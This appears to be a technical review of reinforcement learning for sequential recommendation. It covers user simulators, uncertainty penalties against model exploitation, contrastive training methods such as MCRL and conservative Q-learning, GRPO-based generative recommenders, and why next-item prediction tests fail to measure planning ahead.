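In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to simulate users, using feedback from eight domains, including films, books and news. The simulator receives a user's profile, their history and a list of items, and is scored on how often it picks the item the user chose. Most public datasets don't record which items were on the screen, so the researchers built each list from random items and the output of two standard recommenders, then added the real choice. The score therefore measures whether the simulator can distinguish an item the user consumed from others the user may never have seen.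 In an early trial, training on about 1,000 such cases clearly improved a small model, although larger models without this training still did better on news.

*Beyond Action Imitation* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DASH, which simulates how users of the Chinese company Tencent respond to ads. It predicts whether a user will skip an ad, click on it, convert (for example, by buying) or give negative feedback, and it writes out a line of reasoning. Its input combines the user's past responses to ads with their behaviour in five other content domains. The researchers first trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 4,000 worked examples from a larger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions and well-formed reasoning.

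The researchers measured fidelity with a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of predictions of each action that are correct with the share of real cases of it that the model finds, and gives more weight to common actions. On 1,000 later cases, DASH scored 62.15, compared with 55.18 for the same model without this training and 60.23 for the larger model. It predicted the right action 63.5% of the time. Most of the information came from earlier responses to ads. When the researchers removed these from the larger model's input, its score fell to 37.4. Where the larger model had predicted the wrong action, the researchers told it the right one and asked for a new explanation, so the written reasoning is not a record of what users thought.

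### Why a match with the log is not enough

These scores are all limited because they test the simulator on choices that users made under the old recommender. Suppose the camping shop has shown lanterns only to visitors who searched for lighting, and 40% of them clicked. One user model predicts that 40% of all visitors would click on a lantern, while another predicts 40% for those who searched for lighting and 5% for everyone else. Both match the log, including any held-out part of it. If a new policy shows lanterns to everyone, the first model predicts eight times as many clicks as the second from visitors who didn't search for lighting, and the log doesn't show which prediction is right.

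Random recommendations, such as Taobao's random rankings and the videos that Kuaishou inserted into feeds, help because they show how people respond to items that the old system would not have shown them. But KuaiRand's random videos appeared one at a time among ordinary recommendations, so they provide evidence about single responses and little about how a user would behave after an hour with a very different policy. Shi and colleagues observed that their simulator was more faithful when the new policy resembled the old one, but that a similar policy brings little improvement. A simulator is therefore least reliable for testing policies that would change recommendations the most.

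### What happens when researchers steer a simulator

Researchers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who is easily frustrated. They commonly label each recorded conversation after it ends, then train the simulator to behave according to the label. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) showed that this method is flawed because the label depends partly on what the system in that conversation did.

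In their example, a shopping assistant can recommend one of two items. The better item leads to a purchase 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half the recorded conversations are labelled "bought". A new assistant always recommends the better item and would succeed 80% of the time with real users. But the simulator labels half its users "bought" at the start and makes them behave accordingly, whatever the assistant recommends, so the measured success rate stays at 50% and doesn't show the improvement.

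The researchers tested this on two sets of conversations with chat assistants, which differ from video feeds or shop pages. The table gives results for WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Their proposed simulator predicts the user's mood, mental effort and intention at each turn, using only what has happened so far, instead of using one label for the whole conversation.

| WildChat conversations | Real users | No label | Label assigned afterwards | Turn-by-turn prediction |
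|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns per conversation | 4.31 | 3.55 | 7.37 | 4.78 |
| Words per turn | 113 | 86 | 81 | 110 |
| Highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Step-by-step refinement of a request | 48.4% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 30.2% |

The turn-by-turn method corrects the length of the conversations but not all of the distortions, although Tennenholtz and colleagues write that it resolves them. Its simulated users still make highly detailed requests nearly twice as often as real people, and refine their requests much less often.

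The second test used a new dataset of conversations about buying shoes. The researchers trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tested them with four others. Real users wrote 11.7 words per turn to a very terse assistant, and 11.9% expressed negative feelings. With labels assigned afterwards, simulated users wrote 25.4 words per turn, and 26.8% expressed negative feelings. The turn-by-turn simulator, when also given a description of the assistant, came close to the real users, at 11.8 words and 12.2%.

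A safer way to steer a simulated user is to fix only traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, and let the conversation determine whether the user becomes frustrated. The researcher can't guarantee frustration this way, because a good assistant may prevent it. Researchers simulating a feed could easily make the mistake of treating an outcome as a pre-existing trait, for example by labelling users as "likely to leave" because they left under the old recommender.

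### How a policy exploits a wrong model

A simulator that is accurate on average can still be dangerous to train against, because training searches for whatever earns the highest predicted reward. Suppose the log records three visitors who were shown a lantern, and all three happened to click. The user model may predict that nearly everyone clicks on lanterns. The policy then learns to recommend lanterns to everyone, and the simulated visitors keep clicking. As with overrated items in Q-learning, no real visitor corrects the error, and more training makes the policy rely on it more.

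Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could do well in the Virtual Taobao simulator but badly on the real site. Most logged rankings used small numbers as settings, so they reduced the reward whenever a policy chose unusually large ones. Policies trained with this penalty led to more sales in live tests.

Errors also accumulate over a session. If each predicted response is right 95% of the time and a single mistake sends the simulated session off course, 77% of sessions are still on course after five steps, but only 36% (0.95²⁰) after 20. This is one reason to keep artificial sessions short and start them from logged states. At DASH's accuracy of 63.5%, only 10% would remain on course after five steps. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, since people's choices are partly random and a simulator can be useful without predicting each one, provided it assigns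 them the right probabilities.

The results of Yu and colleagues allow a calculation in terms of probabilities. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most ε. The error in a policy's expected return is then at most

γε / (1 − γ)².

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1, and the highest possible return is 2. With γ = 0.9, the error could be as high as 4.5 out of 10. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a limit of 495, which is useless because the highest possible return is 100. The short horizons common in recommendation limit this error, as they do overestimation in Q-learning. Rewards in recommendation are also predicted, which adds an error that the formula leaves out.

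### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

MOPO's remedy is to train the policy on a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u measures how uncertain the model is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As in value-penalised Q-learning, u is typically the disagreement among several trained models, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes from ordinary randomness in users' behaviour. Suppose three models predict the chance of a click on a stove that the shop has shown thousands of times and on a lantern that it has shown three times. The table uses λ = 1 and takes the standard deviation of the predictions as u.

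| Item | Three predictions | Average | Uncertainty, u | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Lantern | 0.40, 0.70, 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The penalty makes the policy recommend the stove instead of the lantern. If λ times u is always at least as large as the effect of the model's error, a policy's true return is at least as high as its penalised return in the simulator. But nobody can check this condition from a log, and Yu and colleagues used rules of thumb to estimate u.

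The strength of the penalty also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tried several values of the penalty weight, λ, on a four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the simulator by exploiting the simulator's errors. At 2 or above, the policy became too cautious. A value of 1 worked well. The researchers found this out by running the policies, which a recommender team with only a log can't do.

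### Why the penalty favours popular items

In the example, the penalty helps if lanterns really get clicks 40% of the time and hurts if they get 90%. Either way, the policy avoids lanterns because the shop has rarely shown them, and so it collects no further evidence about them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues call this result the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

They measured it in the KuaiRec environment as the share of recommendations from the 12 most popular of 31 categories, which covered 80% of the items in the training data. MOPO's penalty raised this share from 36% to 48%, moving the recommendations part of the way back to the mix in the log. It also made individual recommendations more accurate, raising the average reward per video, measured as the fraction watched, from 0.77 to 0.89. But simulated sessions shortened from 15.6 videos to 12.8, and the total reward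 fell from 12.0 to 11.4, a difference well within the variation between runs. In the KuaiRand environment, the share of popular categories rose only from 31% to 34%, and the total reward did not change.

Their remedy keeps the penalty and adds a second term that favours states in which the old recommender had shown a wide variety of items. The policy learns to steer towards these states, where the log covers more items. In the KuaiRec environment, this cut the share of popular categories to 38% and raised the total reward to 20.5. In the KuaiRand environment, the total reward rose from 10.9 to 11.9.

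Almost none of the gain came from better individual recommendations. On KuaiRec, the average reward per video was 0.77, the same as with no penalty, while sessions lasted 26.7 videos. The longer sessions depend on the rule that simulated users leave when a category repeats. To justify the rule, Gao, Zhang and colleagues examined logs from Kuaishou and from the music service Last.fm. Among users who were about equally active, those who saw or heard more repetition were generally less likely to return the next day. This supports the idea that repetition puts users off to some extent, but people who are losing interest may also choose more repetitive material. A lower chance of returning the next day is also a much milder response than leaving at once.

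## What does contrastive learning add to a reinforcement-learning recommender?

The user models described so far produce artificial sessions for a policy to train on. A recommender can also learn to predict rewards and next states without simulating anything, because the prediction task itself trains the backbone to represent histories better. In 2023, Li and colleagues built Model-enhanced Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (MCRL) on this idea. (Researchers also use the name "contrastive reinforcement learning" for an unrelated method, which trains an agent to reach a chosen goal state and uses a contrastive loss to estimate how likely each action is to lead there.)

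Li and colleagues wanted to make up for two gaps in shopping logs. Rewards are sparse, because purchases are rare and each event records the reward of only one item in one state. The logs also contain no rejections, only items that earned a reward, so a network trained on the log alone could score well by predicting a click or a purchase for every item.

### The InfoNCE loss

A contrastive loss trains a network to give matching pairs of vectors a high similarity and mismatched pairs a low one. The usual choice is InfoNCE, which appears in both MCRL and the method of Mozifian, Sylvain and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Challenges in Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems with Conservative Objectives*. For a matching pair with similarity s⁺ and K mismatched pairs with similarities s₁ … s_K, the loss is

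−log [ exp(s⁺/T) / (exp(s⁺/T) + exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_K/T)) ],

where T is a setting called the temperature. This is the cross-entropy loss of next-item training, applied to a short list of candidates instead of the whole catalogue.

Suppose a network's output has a similarity of 0.8 to the vector it should match and similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. At a temperature of T = 1, the three exponentials are 2.23, 1.22 and 1.11. The true match's probability is 2.23 / 4.55, or 48.9%, and the loss is −log 0.489, or about 0.72. Raising the first similarity or lowering either of the others would reduce the loss. At T = 0.1, the same similarities give the true match a probability of 99.7%, and the loss is 0.003. A low temperature therefore leaves little to learn from negatives that are already clearly worse, and training concentrates on those that are nearly as similar as the true match.

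### How MCRL works

MCRL starts with a value function V(s), which it fits by expectile regression, the asymmetric loss that implicit Q-learning also uses. For each logged step, it applies this loss to the error

u = r + γV′(s′) − V(s),

where V′ is a copy of the value network that changes more slowly. As in implicit Q-learning, a setting τ above 0.5 makes positive errors count for more. MCRL has no Q-function. Its value network outputs one number per state, whereas a Q head for RetailRocket outputs 70,852, one for each item. The target also contains no maximum over items, which removes that source of overestimation.

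A second network contains the backbone and three heads, one of which is the policy while the other two make predictions. Each predictor takes z, the backbone's vector for the current history, together with an item's vector, and passes them through two ordinary layers.

The reward predictor sorts each item into one of three classes: no interaction, click or purchase. Li and colleagues treated reward prediction as classification because a reward is a single number, which makes similarity hard to define. In the camping shop's log, the visitor who looked at two tents then clicked on the sleeping mat, so the mat's correct class is "click". If the predictor gives that class a probability of 60%, the cross-entropy loss is 0.51. Training also draws 30 random items that the visitor never interacted with and labels each one "no interaction". If the predictor gives that label a probability of 90% for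 one of these items, the item's loss is 0.11. L_r is the sum of these losses.

The next-state predictor outputs 64 numbers, which should resemble z′, the backbone's vector for the history "small tent, large tent, mat". MCRL encourages this with an InfoNCE loss, L_p. The matching pair is z′ and the prediction for the mat. The mismatched pairs combine z′ with the predictions for the 30 random items, since choosing a fishing rod, for example, would not have led to that history.

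Li and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine and set the temperature to 1. With 30 negatives, the formula gives the true match a probability of at most 20%, even when its similarity is 1 and every negative's is −1. The loss therefore keeps pushing on negatives that the network already separates perfectly. They also weight the terms by reward, which they say removes the need to tune the temperature, but they do not give the weighted formula.

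The policy head learns to imitate the log, with each step weighted by its estimated return:

L_π = −(r + γV′(s′)) × log π(a | s).

In the earlier example, the mat had an estimated return of 0.55 and a third tent 0.3, so a step in which a visitor chose the mat counts nearly twice as much as one in which they chose the tent. The weight is never negative, so training still makes every logged item more probable. As in SAC, a step early in a long session also gets a high weight almost regardless of the item.

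The combined objective for the second network is

L = αL_π + L_r + L_p,

with α = 1 in every experiment except GRU4Rec on Yoochoose. In each round of training, MCRL draws a batch of logged steps, updates the value function, draws the negatives and then updates the backbone and its three heads.

After training, only the policy head ranks items, so the two predictors affect recommendations only through the backbone they helped train. MCRL never uses a predicted state to generate another step, so prediction errors can't accumulate over a session and the policy can't exploit errors in the predicted reward. However, this also means that MCRL can't learn from sessions that are missing from the log.

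The next-state predictor can succeed without learning how users respond. The next state in these logs is always the old history plus the next item, so the predictor only has to learn how a history's vector changes when a given item is added. Training it may still help the backbone, because the backbone has to produce different vectors for histories that end in different items.

### Random negatives and lucky outcomes

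Some randomly drawn items will be ones the visitor would have liked, but this is rare in a large catalogue. If a visitor would have liked 100 of RetailRocket's 70,852 items, 30 draws would include at least one of them about 4% of the time.

A bigger weakness is that random negatives are easy to tell apart from logged items. A network can learn that someone comparing tents doesn't want a phone case without learning whether they would prefer the lantern or the stove. MCRL also draws every item with equal probability, so most negatives are obscure while most logged items are fairly popular, and the reward predictor can separate the two largely by popularity. An item that visitors never came across can appear in training only as a negative. The predictor then learns to predict no interest in it, although the log contains no evidence that anyone turned it down.

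A different problem is that MCRL's value function can overvalue a state because of lucky outcomes. Kostrikov and colleagues designed implicit Q-learning to avoid this by averaging over the outcomes of a step before applying the asymmetric loss, but MCRL applies the loss to the whole step. Suppose that every visitor in some state goes to the stove next, that half of them add it to the cart (reward 1) and half only look at it (reward 0.2), and that all of them then leave. The state is worth the average, 0.6. With τ = 0.7, MCRL's value function settles at 0.76, a return that no choice of item produced, while implicit Q-learning would arrive at 0.6.

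MCRL would also settle at 0.76 if half the visitors went to the stove and always bought it, and the other half went to a third tent and only looked. In that case some optimism is reasonable, because showing everyone the stove might bring in more than 0.6. The value function can't distinguish these cases. The low discount factor limits the damage, since an excess of 0.16 in one state adds only 0.08 to the previous step's weight. Li and colleagues do not list τ among their settings, so the size of the effect in their experiments is unknown.

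### Results on the shopping logs

Li and colleagues tested MCRL on RetailRocket and Yoochoose with three backbones. They used 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and averaged the results of three runs. The discount factor and rewards were the same as in the camping example. They compared MCRL with implicit Q-learning, SQN, SAC and CDARL, a 2022 method that also combines contrastive learning with reinforcement learning, by altering the training data and adding an artificial reward. The table gives HR@5, with the whole catalogue ranked.

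| Training method | RetailRocket purchases, SASRec | RetailRocket purchases, GRU4Rec | RetailRocket clicks, GRU4Rec | Yoochoose purchases, SASRec | Yoochoose purchases, GRU4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-item training only | 0.527 | 0.461 | 0.223 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.532 | 0.265 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| SQN | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.249 | 0.434 | 0.423 |
| SAC | 0.562 | 0.494 | 0.245 | 0.454 | 0.439 |
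| CDARL | 0.578 | 0.588 | 0.292 | 0.452 | 0.473 |
| MCRL | 0.655 | 0.597 | 0.278 | 0.463 | 0.459 |

MCRL's biggest leads are for RetailRocket purchases. With SASRec it scored 0.655 against 0.578 for the next-best method, and with Caser 0.488 against 0.407. Its other leads are much smaller. On Yoochoose with SASRec, MCRL beat SAC by less than 0.01. That test set holds roughly 4,400 purchases, so the lead amounts to fewer than 40, and Li and colleagues report no margins of error.

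Their text also overstates the results. They report that MCRL had "the highest scores in all situations" on RetailRocket, but CDARL did better on all six measures of click prediction with GRU4Rec, and on two of the six with SASRec. On Yoochoose, the only exception they name is purchase prediction with the Caser backbone, where SAC came first, but CDARL also beat MCRL on all six measures of purchase prediction with GRU4Rec.

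Li and colleagues think MCRL helps more on RetailRocket because its larger catalogue makes rewards sparser. This fits their explanation of the method, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that sparser rewards are the reason.

### Which parts of MCRL matter

Li and colleagues tested MCRL's parts by removing or replacing them one at a time on RetailRocket. With all three backbones, adding either predictor improved results, and adding both worked best. The next-state predictor helped GRU4Rec more, while the reward predictor helped Caser and SASRec more. Adding both predictors to implicit Q-learning also improved it, so their benefit doesn't depend on MCRL's value function.

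Training the predictors without negatives lowered both HR and NDCG for clicks and purchases. This supports using negatives, but it is unclear how far the result applies to the next-state predictor. Without mismatched pairs, the numerator and denominator of the InfoNCE fraction are equal, so the loss is zero whatever the network outputs. Simply deleting the negatives would therefore leave this predictor untrained, and Li and colleagues do not describe a replacement loss. A few negatives seem to be enough, since results with GRU4Rec barely changed beyond five.

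MCRL's value function also did better than a version with implicit Q-learning's value function and policy weights, even though MCRL's tends to overvalue lucky outcomes. But all these scores measure agreement with the log, and a value function that is too optimistic about some states can still help a model imitate it. Changing the discount factor moved the hit ratio by less than 3%, so the gains may not come from planning ahead at all.

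### Contrasting altered histories

MCRL keeps the history fixed and contrasts the logged item with others. Ren, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive State Augmentations for Reinforcement Learning-Based Recommender Systems*, instead altered the history or the backbone's vector for it, to train the value function on states that are close to the logged ones but missing from the log. They tried four alterations: adding either of two kinds of small random noise to the vector, setting one number in the vector to zero, and replacing one item in the history with a blank. The method assumes that these small changes leave the reward of the next item about the same. This is plausible for slight noise, but less so when a short history loses its most informative item, so they blanked out items only in histories of more than three items.

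Their starting point is SQN, with its supervised head and Q head. They add the Q-learning loss for two altered copies of each state, and then a contrastive loss on the Q-values:

−log σ( (Q(s_other, a) − Q̄)² − (Q(s, a) − Q̄)² ).

Here Q̄ is the average value of the logged item over the altered copies, s_other is a state from a randomly chosen other session, and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the mat has a Q of 0.55 in the original state, 0.53 on average in the altered copies and 0.10 in the state from the other session. The loss is 0.61. If its Q in the other session were 0.50 instead, the loss would be 0.69. Training therefore pushes the values in different sessions apart, without regard to which one should be higher. It does this even though two visitors might have equally good reasons to want a sleeping mat.

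On RetailRocket with SASRec, the top-five hit ratio for purchases was 0.534 for next-item training, 0.565 for SQN and 0.568 to 0.587 for the four alterations. On Yoochoose with the same backbone, it was 0.443 for SQN and 0.436 to 0.455 for the alterations. The method also gave small gains on most tests with a private dataset from the Chinese shopping platform Meituan, although blanking out items sometimes did worse than SQN on that dataset.

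Much of the improvement comes from the altered histories rather than the contrast. With GRU4Rec on Yoochoose, adding one kind of noise and the contrastive loss raised HR@5 from SQN's 0.431 to 0.446, and it stayed at 0.446 when Ren and colleagues removed the loss. Removing the loss mattered most with SASRec and the other kind of noise, where HR@5 fell from 0.436 to 0.409. Plain SQN scored 0.443 with SASRec, so the contrastive loss only partly repaired the harm from the noise.

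Ren and colleagues also ran ten rounds of recommendations in an environment built from KuaiRec, the dataset in which people watched almost every video. Their method collected more total watch time, relative to the videos' length, than SQN or next-item training, and the gap grew over the rounds. They took this as a sign of reinforcement learning's long-term advantage. But the environment looks up each response in a fixed table, so an earlier recommendation can't change how a user responds to a later one. A policy that is slightly better at every recommendation would also produce a growing gap.

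### When negatives make training unstable

Negatives can also harm training. Mozifian and colleagues re-ran SNQN and SA2C, the two methods by Xin and Arapakis that add randomly drawn items to Q-learning as negatives. Both reached high accuracy early in training, then got worse as their Q-values diverged. Using more than the original ten negatives made the decline steeper. On Yoochoose, SA2C diverged even with its correction for the old recommender turned on. Reporting only each run's best score would hide this decline, so Mozifian and colleagues recommend publishing results for the whole course of training.

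They suspect that over-optimistic Q-values are the cause. This is plausible because, in SNQN's loss for negatives, the target for each untouched item includes the highest Q-value in the same state. If that value is too high, it raises the targets of ten more items at every step, and using more negatives spreads the error further. MCRL's negatives have fixed labels that don't depend on estimated Q-values, which may be why adding more made no difference in MCRL.

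Their own method, SASRec-CCQL, adds two losses to SAC. One is InfoNCE on histories: two versions of the same history, with some items in a different order, form the matching pair, and other users' histories in the batch serve as negatives. The other loss comes from conservative Q-learning, a method that holds down the values of items the log doesn't support. It adds the penalty

log (sum of exp Q(s, a) over the items) − Q(s, logged item).

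The penalty is smaller when the logged item has a higher Q-value than the others. It has the same form as InfoNCE, with Q-values in place of similarities and a temperature of 1. Mozifian and colleagues apply it to items the user never interacted with, and acknowledge that this treats a missing interaction as a lack of interest.

Training with both the contrastive loss and the conservative penalty remained stable as the number of negatives grew, though it was slower on RetailRocket. The stability and most of the gain in accuracy seem to come from the conservative penalty. Over ten runs on Yoochoose, HR@5 for purchases was 0.393 for SAC, 0.392 with the contrastive loss on histories and 0.473 with both additions. Another table in the same paper gives 0.444, 0.419 and 0.496, so there the contrastive loss alone made the predictions worse. On RetailRocket the scores were 0.606, 0.611 and 0.613,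 and these differences are too small to credit either addition with much improvement.

The two Yoochoose tables also show how much such scores depend on the procedure. Mozifian and colleagues averaged the five best checkpoints, which are snapshots of the network saved during training, and this favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Their plain SASRec has an HR@5 of 0.586 for RetailRocket purchases, compared with 0.534 in Ren and colleagues' paper and 0.527 in Li and colleagues'. These scores for the same model differ by up to 0.059, not far below MCRL's lead of 0.077 over CDARL, so the published scores are not a sound basis for ranking the three contrastive methods.

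### Contrastive methods since 2024

A recommender can avoid treating unseen items as rejected by contrasting items within a user's own history. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Representation for Interactive Recommendation*, rank the items in a history by the attention weight the network gives them. The top item is the reference point, a random item from the rest of the top half is its match, and the items in the bottom half are negatives. With six items in the history, the match comes from rank two or three, and ranks four to six are the negatives. The loss is given less weight when the match has a lower rank. However, the labels come from the network's own attention weights, so if it gives most weight to the wrong item, the contrastive loss reinforces the mistake.

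In the Virtual Taobao simulator, this method found a good policy after about 8,000 simulated sessions, while the rival methods had not found one as good after 20,000. Without the contrastive loss, the same network learned quickly at first and then fell back to the level of the others. Contrastive learning helped when Li, Feng and colleagues ran it as a separate training step, but brought no visible improvement when they added it to the value function's loss. They tested the method only in simulators, and Virtual Taobao is a poor test of long-term recommendation for the reasons given earlier.

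The closest successor to MCRL is *TADT-CSA* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Kuaishou, which also trains a reward predictor and a contrastive next-state predictor to improve how the system represents its users. Its policy is a Decision Transformer, a network that receives a target return along with the history and predicts which item would follow in a session with that return. Because the number of possible states is huge, the system assigns each one to one of 64 learned codes. The contrastive predictor learns to distinguish the code that came next from randomly chosen others, so its negatives are wrong next states rather than wrong items.

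Their own tests give little evidence that the contrastive part helps. The table shows results on KuaiRand for versions with successively more parts removed. Recall@5 equals HR@5 when there is one correct item.

| Version | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.614 |
| State codes no longer depend on the recent trend in returns | 0.594 |
| Also without the contrastive next-state predictor | 0.616 |
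| Also without the reward predictor | 0.299 |
| No state codes or predictors at all | 0.605 |

Removing the contrastive predictor raised the score on all six measures in the paper. Removing the reward predictor as well halved the score, presumably because the codes then carried too little information about what users liked. A system with no codes did almost as well as the full one, so the reward predictor mainly made up for information lost in the codes.

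Gao, Liu and colleagues also ran a five-day A/B test on the video app Kwai in March 2025, with 20% of users in the experimental group. They added the codes and both predictors to Soft Actor-Critic (the well-known algorithm, not Xin and colleagues' SAC). Watch time for live streams rose by 10.3%. The gain is large, but the team gave no margin of error. They also tested everything together, so the experiment can't show whether the contrastive loss caused the gain, and five days is too short to show whether the increase lasted.

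### Negatives in generative recommenders

Newer systems often generate recommendations the way a language model generates text. Each item has a code of a few tokens, which the model produces one at a time. Developers then fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning, commonly using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model proposes a group of items, and GRPO scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If one of eight proposals is the item the user took next, and only that one earns a reward of 1, it scores +2.6 and the other seven score −0.4 each. The model's own wrong proposals replace random negatives. They are harder to distinguish from the right item than a random negative, such as a phone case for someone buying a tent, because the model gave them a high probability.

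This approach also has trouble with negatives, because a model that proposes items for the same history many times often repeats itself and so sees few distinct wrong answers. *MiniOneRec* (2025) solves this with beam search, which keeps the most probable codes at each step and never returns the same item twice. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) describes generating 1.5 times as many items as needed, keeping the correct one if it is there, and choosing the rest to be as varied as possible.

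Sparse rewards also become a problem again. If all eight proposals miss, they all earn zero, and comparing them gives the model no training signal. *OneRec-Think* (2025) reports that this usually happens when a model writes out its reasoning before recommending. It therefore gives partial credit based on how many tokens the best candidate shares with the correct item's code.

Instability has also reappeared, for a new reason. GRPO multiplies each update by the ratio of an item's current probability to its probability when the model proposed it. A cap limits this ratio for good items, but Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, point out that nothing limits it for bad ones. If the probability of a wrong token has risen from 0.1% to 5%, its update counts about 50 times as much as an ordinary one, and a few such cases can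 dominate a round of training. Their replacement limits updates for both good and bad items, and shrinks them as the model becomes confident that a good item is good or a bad one is bad. They report steadier training than with the other algorithms they tried, and competitive accuracy. The rewards in their experiments come from a fixed model that scores each next item, so the method addresses the stability of training, not long-term rewards.

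## Do the reported gains come from planning ahead?

Most of the methods described so far aim to increase the total reward over a session, but their published gains are mainly in predicting the next item. SQN, SAC and MCRL usually do this better than models trained only to predict the next item. There is no obvious reason why they should, because a policy that plans ahead should sometimes pass up an immediate click for something better later.

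Li and colleagues justify the test by giving no reward for a recommended item if the user did not interact with it. They conclude that cumulative reward, which they equate with long-term engagement, is proportional to the hit ratio and NDCG. But this is only the sum of immediate rewards from recorded sessions, which continue as logged whatever the model recommends. If the camping shop's visitor went on to a third tent, a model that recommended the sleeping mat gets no reward, even if the mat would have led to a purchase.

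### What next-item prediction leaves out

Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, searched the proceedings of nine conferences from January 2017 to October 2022. They found 39 papers that used reinforcement learning to recommend items in sequence. Of these, 24 evaluated their methods on recorded data, 22 of them using next-item prediction. The other 15 papers used only live platforms or simulators.

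Deffayet and colleagues object that the test ignores how a recommendation affects what the user does afterwards. Recording delayed outcomes, such as whether a product satisfied its buyer over its whole lifetime, would measure the value of each item better, but it still wouldn't show whether a varied series of recommendations kept the user from getting bored.

Deffayet and colleagues also object that the test favours policies that copy the old recommender. In the ten-item simulation that YouTube's researchers used, the logging policy showed the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best item once. On a next-item test with that log, a model that always recommended the best item would be right 1.8% of the time, and one that always recommended the worst would be right 18% of the time. They accept that counting only purchases or high ratings reduces the problem, but users can't buy a good item they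 never came across.

Finally, the test can hide dangerous overestimation. A model scores a hit on HR@10 if it ranks the true next item ninth, even if it has drastically overrated the item it ranks first. A live system would show the overrated item at the top, and the log usually doesn't show how that user would have responded to it. This is a serious problem for recommenders that rank items by Q-value, but it matters less for SQN and MCRL, which rank items with a head trained to imitate the log.

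### What an ideal planner would score

*On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte, 2024) proves that a policy with the highest possible long-term reward can do arbitrarily badly at next-item prediction. The proof uses only two items. Suppose 98 visitors to the camping shop looked at the stove and left, and one visitor looked at a tent and then the stove, which makes 100 events to predict. An ideal next-item model recommends the stove to every new visitor. It predicts 99 events correctly and misses only the tent.

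With a reward of 0.2 for a click and γ = 0.5, the stove led to a return of 0.2 in this log, while the tent led to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The optimal policy therefore recommends the tent first, and it gets only two events right. Adding more visitors who looked only at the stove makes the gap as large as one likes. (The printed proof overstates the ratio between the two scores, which is (n + 1)/2 for n such visitors, but the conclusion holds.)

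Showing everyone the tent may still be a bad idea, because the policy is optimal only if every visitor would click on the tent. The log contains no refusals that could correct this assumption.

Labarca and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy can never beat an ideal next-item model on this kind of test. The ideal model ranks items by how often each one came next after a given history, so swapping any two items in its ranking can't raise its score.

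Both theorems concern ideal models tested on the data they were fitted to. A real network has limited capacity and has to predict sessions it has never seen, so an extra training objective could still help it generalise. The theorems rule out only the explanation that planning ahead itself improves test results. Labarca and colleagues therefore looked for something else the backbone might be learning from SQN's Q-learning loss.

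### Replacing Q-learning with a count

With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the weights on the next rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 2. The first two weights make up 75% of this total, and the first three make up 87.5%. A Q-value therefore depends mostly on whether the next two or three events are clicks or purchases. With the rewards from the camping example, a click followed by the end of the session is worth 0.2, and two purchases followed by the end are worth 1.5.

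To test whether this short horizon explained SQN's gains, the researchers replaced the Q head with one that predicted the types of the next two events, such as "click, then purchase" or "click, then end". With GRU4Rec on RetailRocket, SQN had raised HR@5 for purchases from 0.160 to 0.192. HR@5 was only 0.164 when the new head predicted two event types, and 0.170 when it predicted three.

They also tested EVAL, a version of SQN whose target uses the value of the item the user actually took next, as in SARSA, instead of the highest value of any item. The Q head then estimates the return of the logged behaviour instead of learning a better policy. EVAL scored 0.196, slightly higher than SQN.

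Next, they examined which features of a session best explained the Q head's outputs. With the Caser backbone, the number of past events had an importance score of 18.5, compared with 5.8 for the number of events still to come. The return that actually followed in the log, which the Q head is supposed to estimate, scored only 1.8. Even a good Q-function would follow the actual return loosely, since visitors aren't fully predictable, but the Q head's outputs seem to have depended largely on how long the session had already lasted.

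So they replaced the Q head with one trained to output the number of items in the user's history. This task involves no rewards, discount factor or future events. The table gives HR@5 for purchases on RetailRocket. NextItNet is a convolutional network designed to process longer histories than Caser can.

| Backbone | Next-item training only | With SQN | With EVAL | With history length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
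| GRU4Rec | 0.160 | 0.192 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| Caser | 0.168 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| SASRec | 0.246 | 0.301 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| NextItNet | 0.228 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.300 |

Predicting the history length did at least as well as SQN with GRU4Rec and Caser, and nearly as well with SASRec. SQN was clearly ahead only with NextItNet, where predicting the length gave about 70% of SQN's gain. Labarca and colleagues suspect that NextItNet already tracks history length, so training it to predict the length helps less, but they haven't tested this. The results on Yoochoose were broadly similar, except that predicting the length hardly helped SASRec (0.374, compared with 0.371 for next-item training and 0.383 for SQN).

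An extra task can also make recommendations worse. When the researchers trained the second head to predict the number of future events, HR@5 fell from 0.228 to 0.198 with NextItNet and from 0.168 to 0.030 with Caser. They blame the target's high variance, since a new visitor might stay for two events or for fifty.

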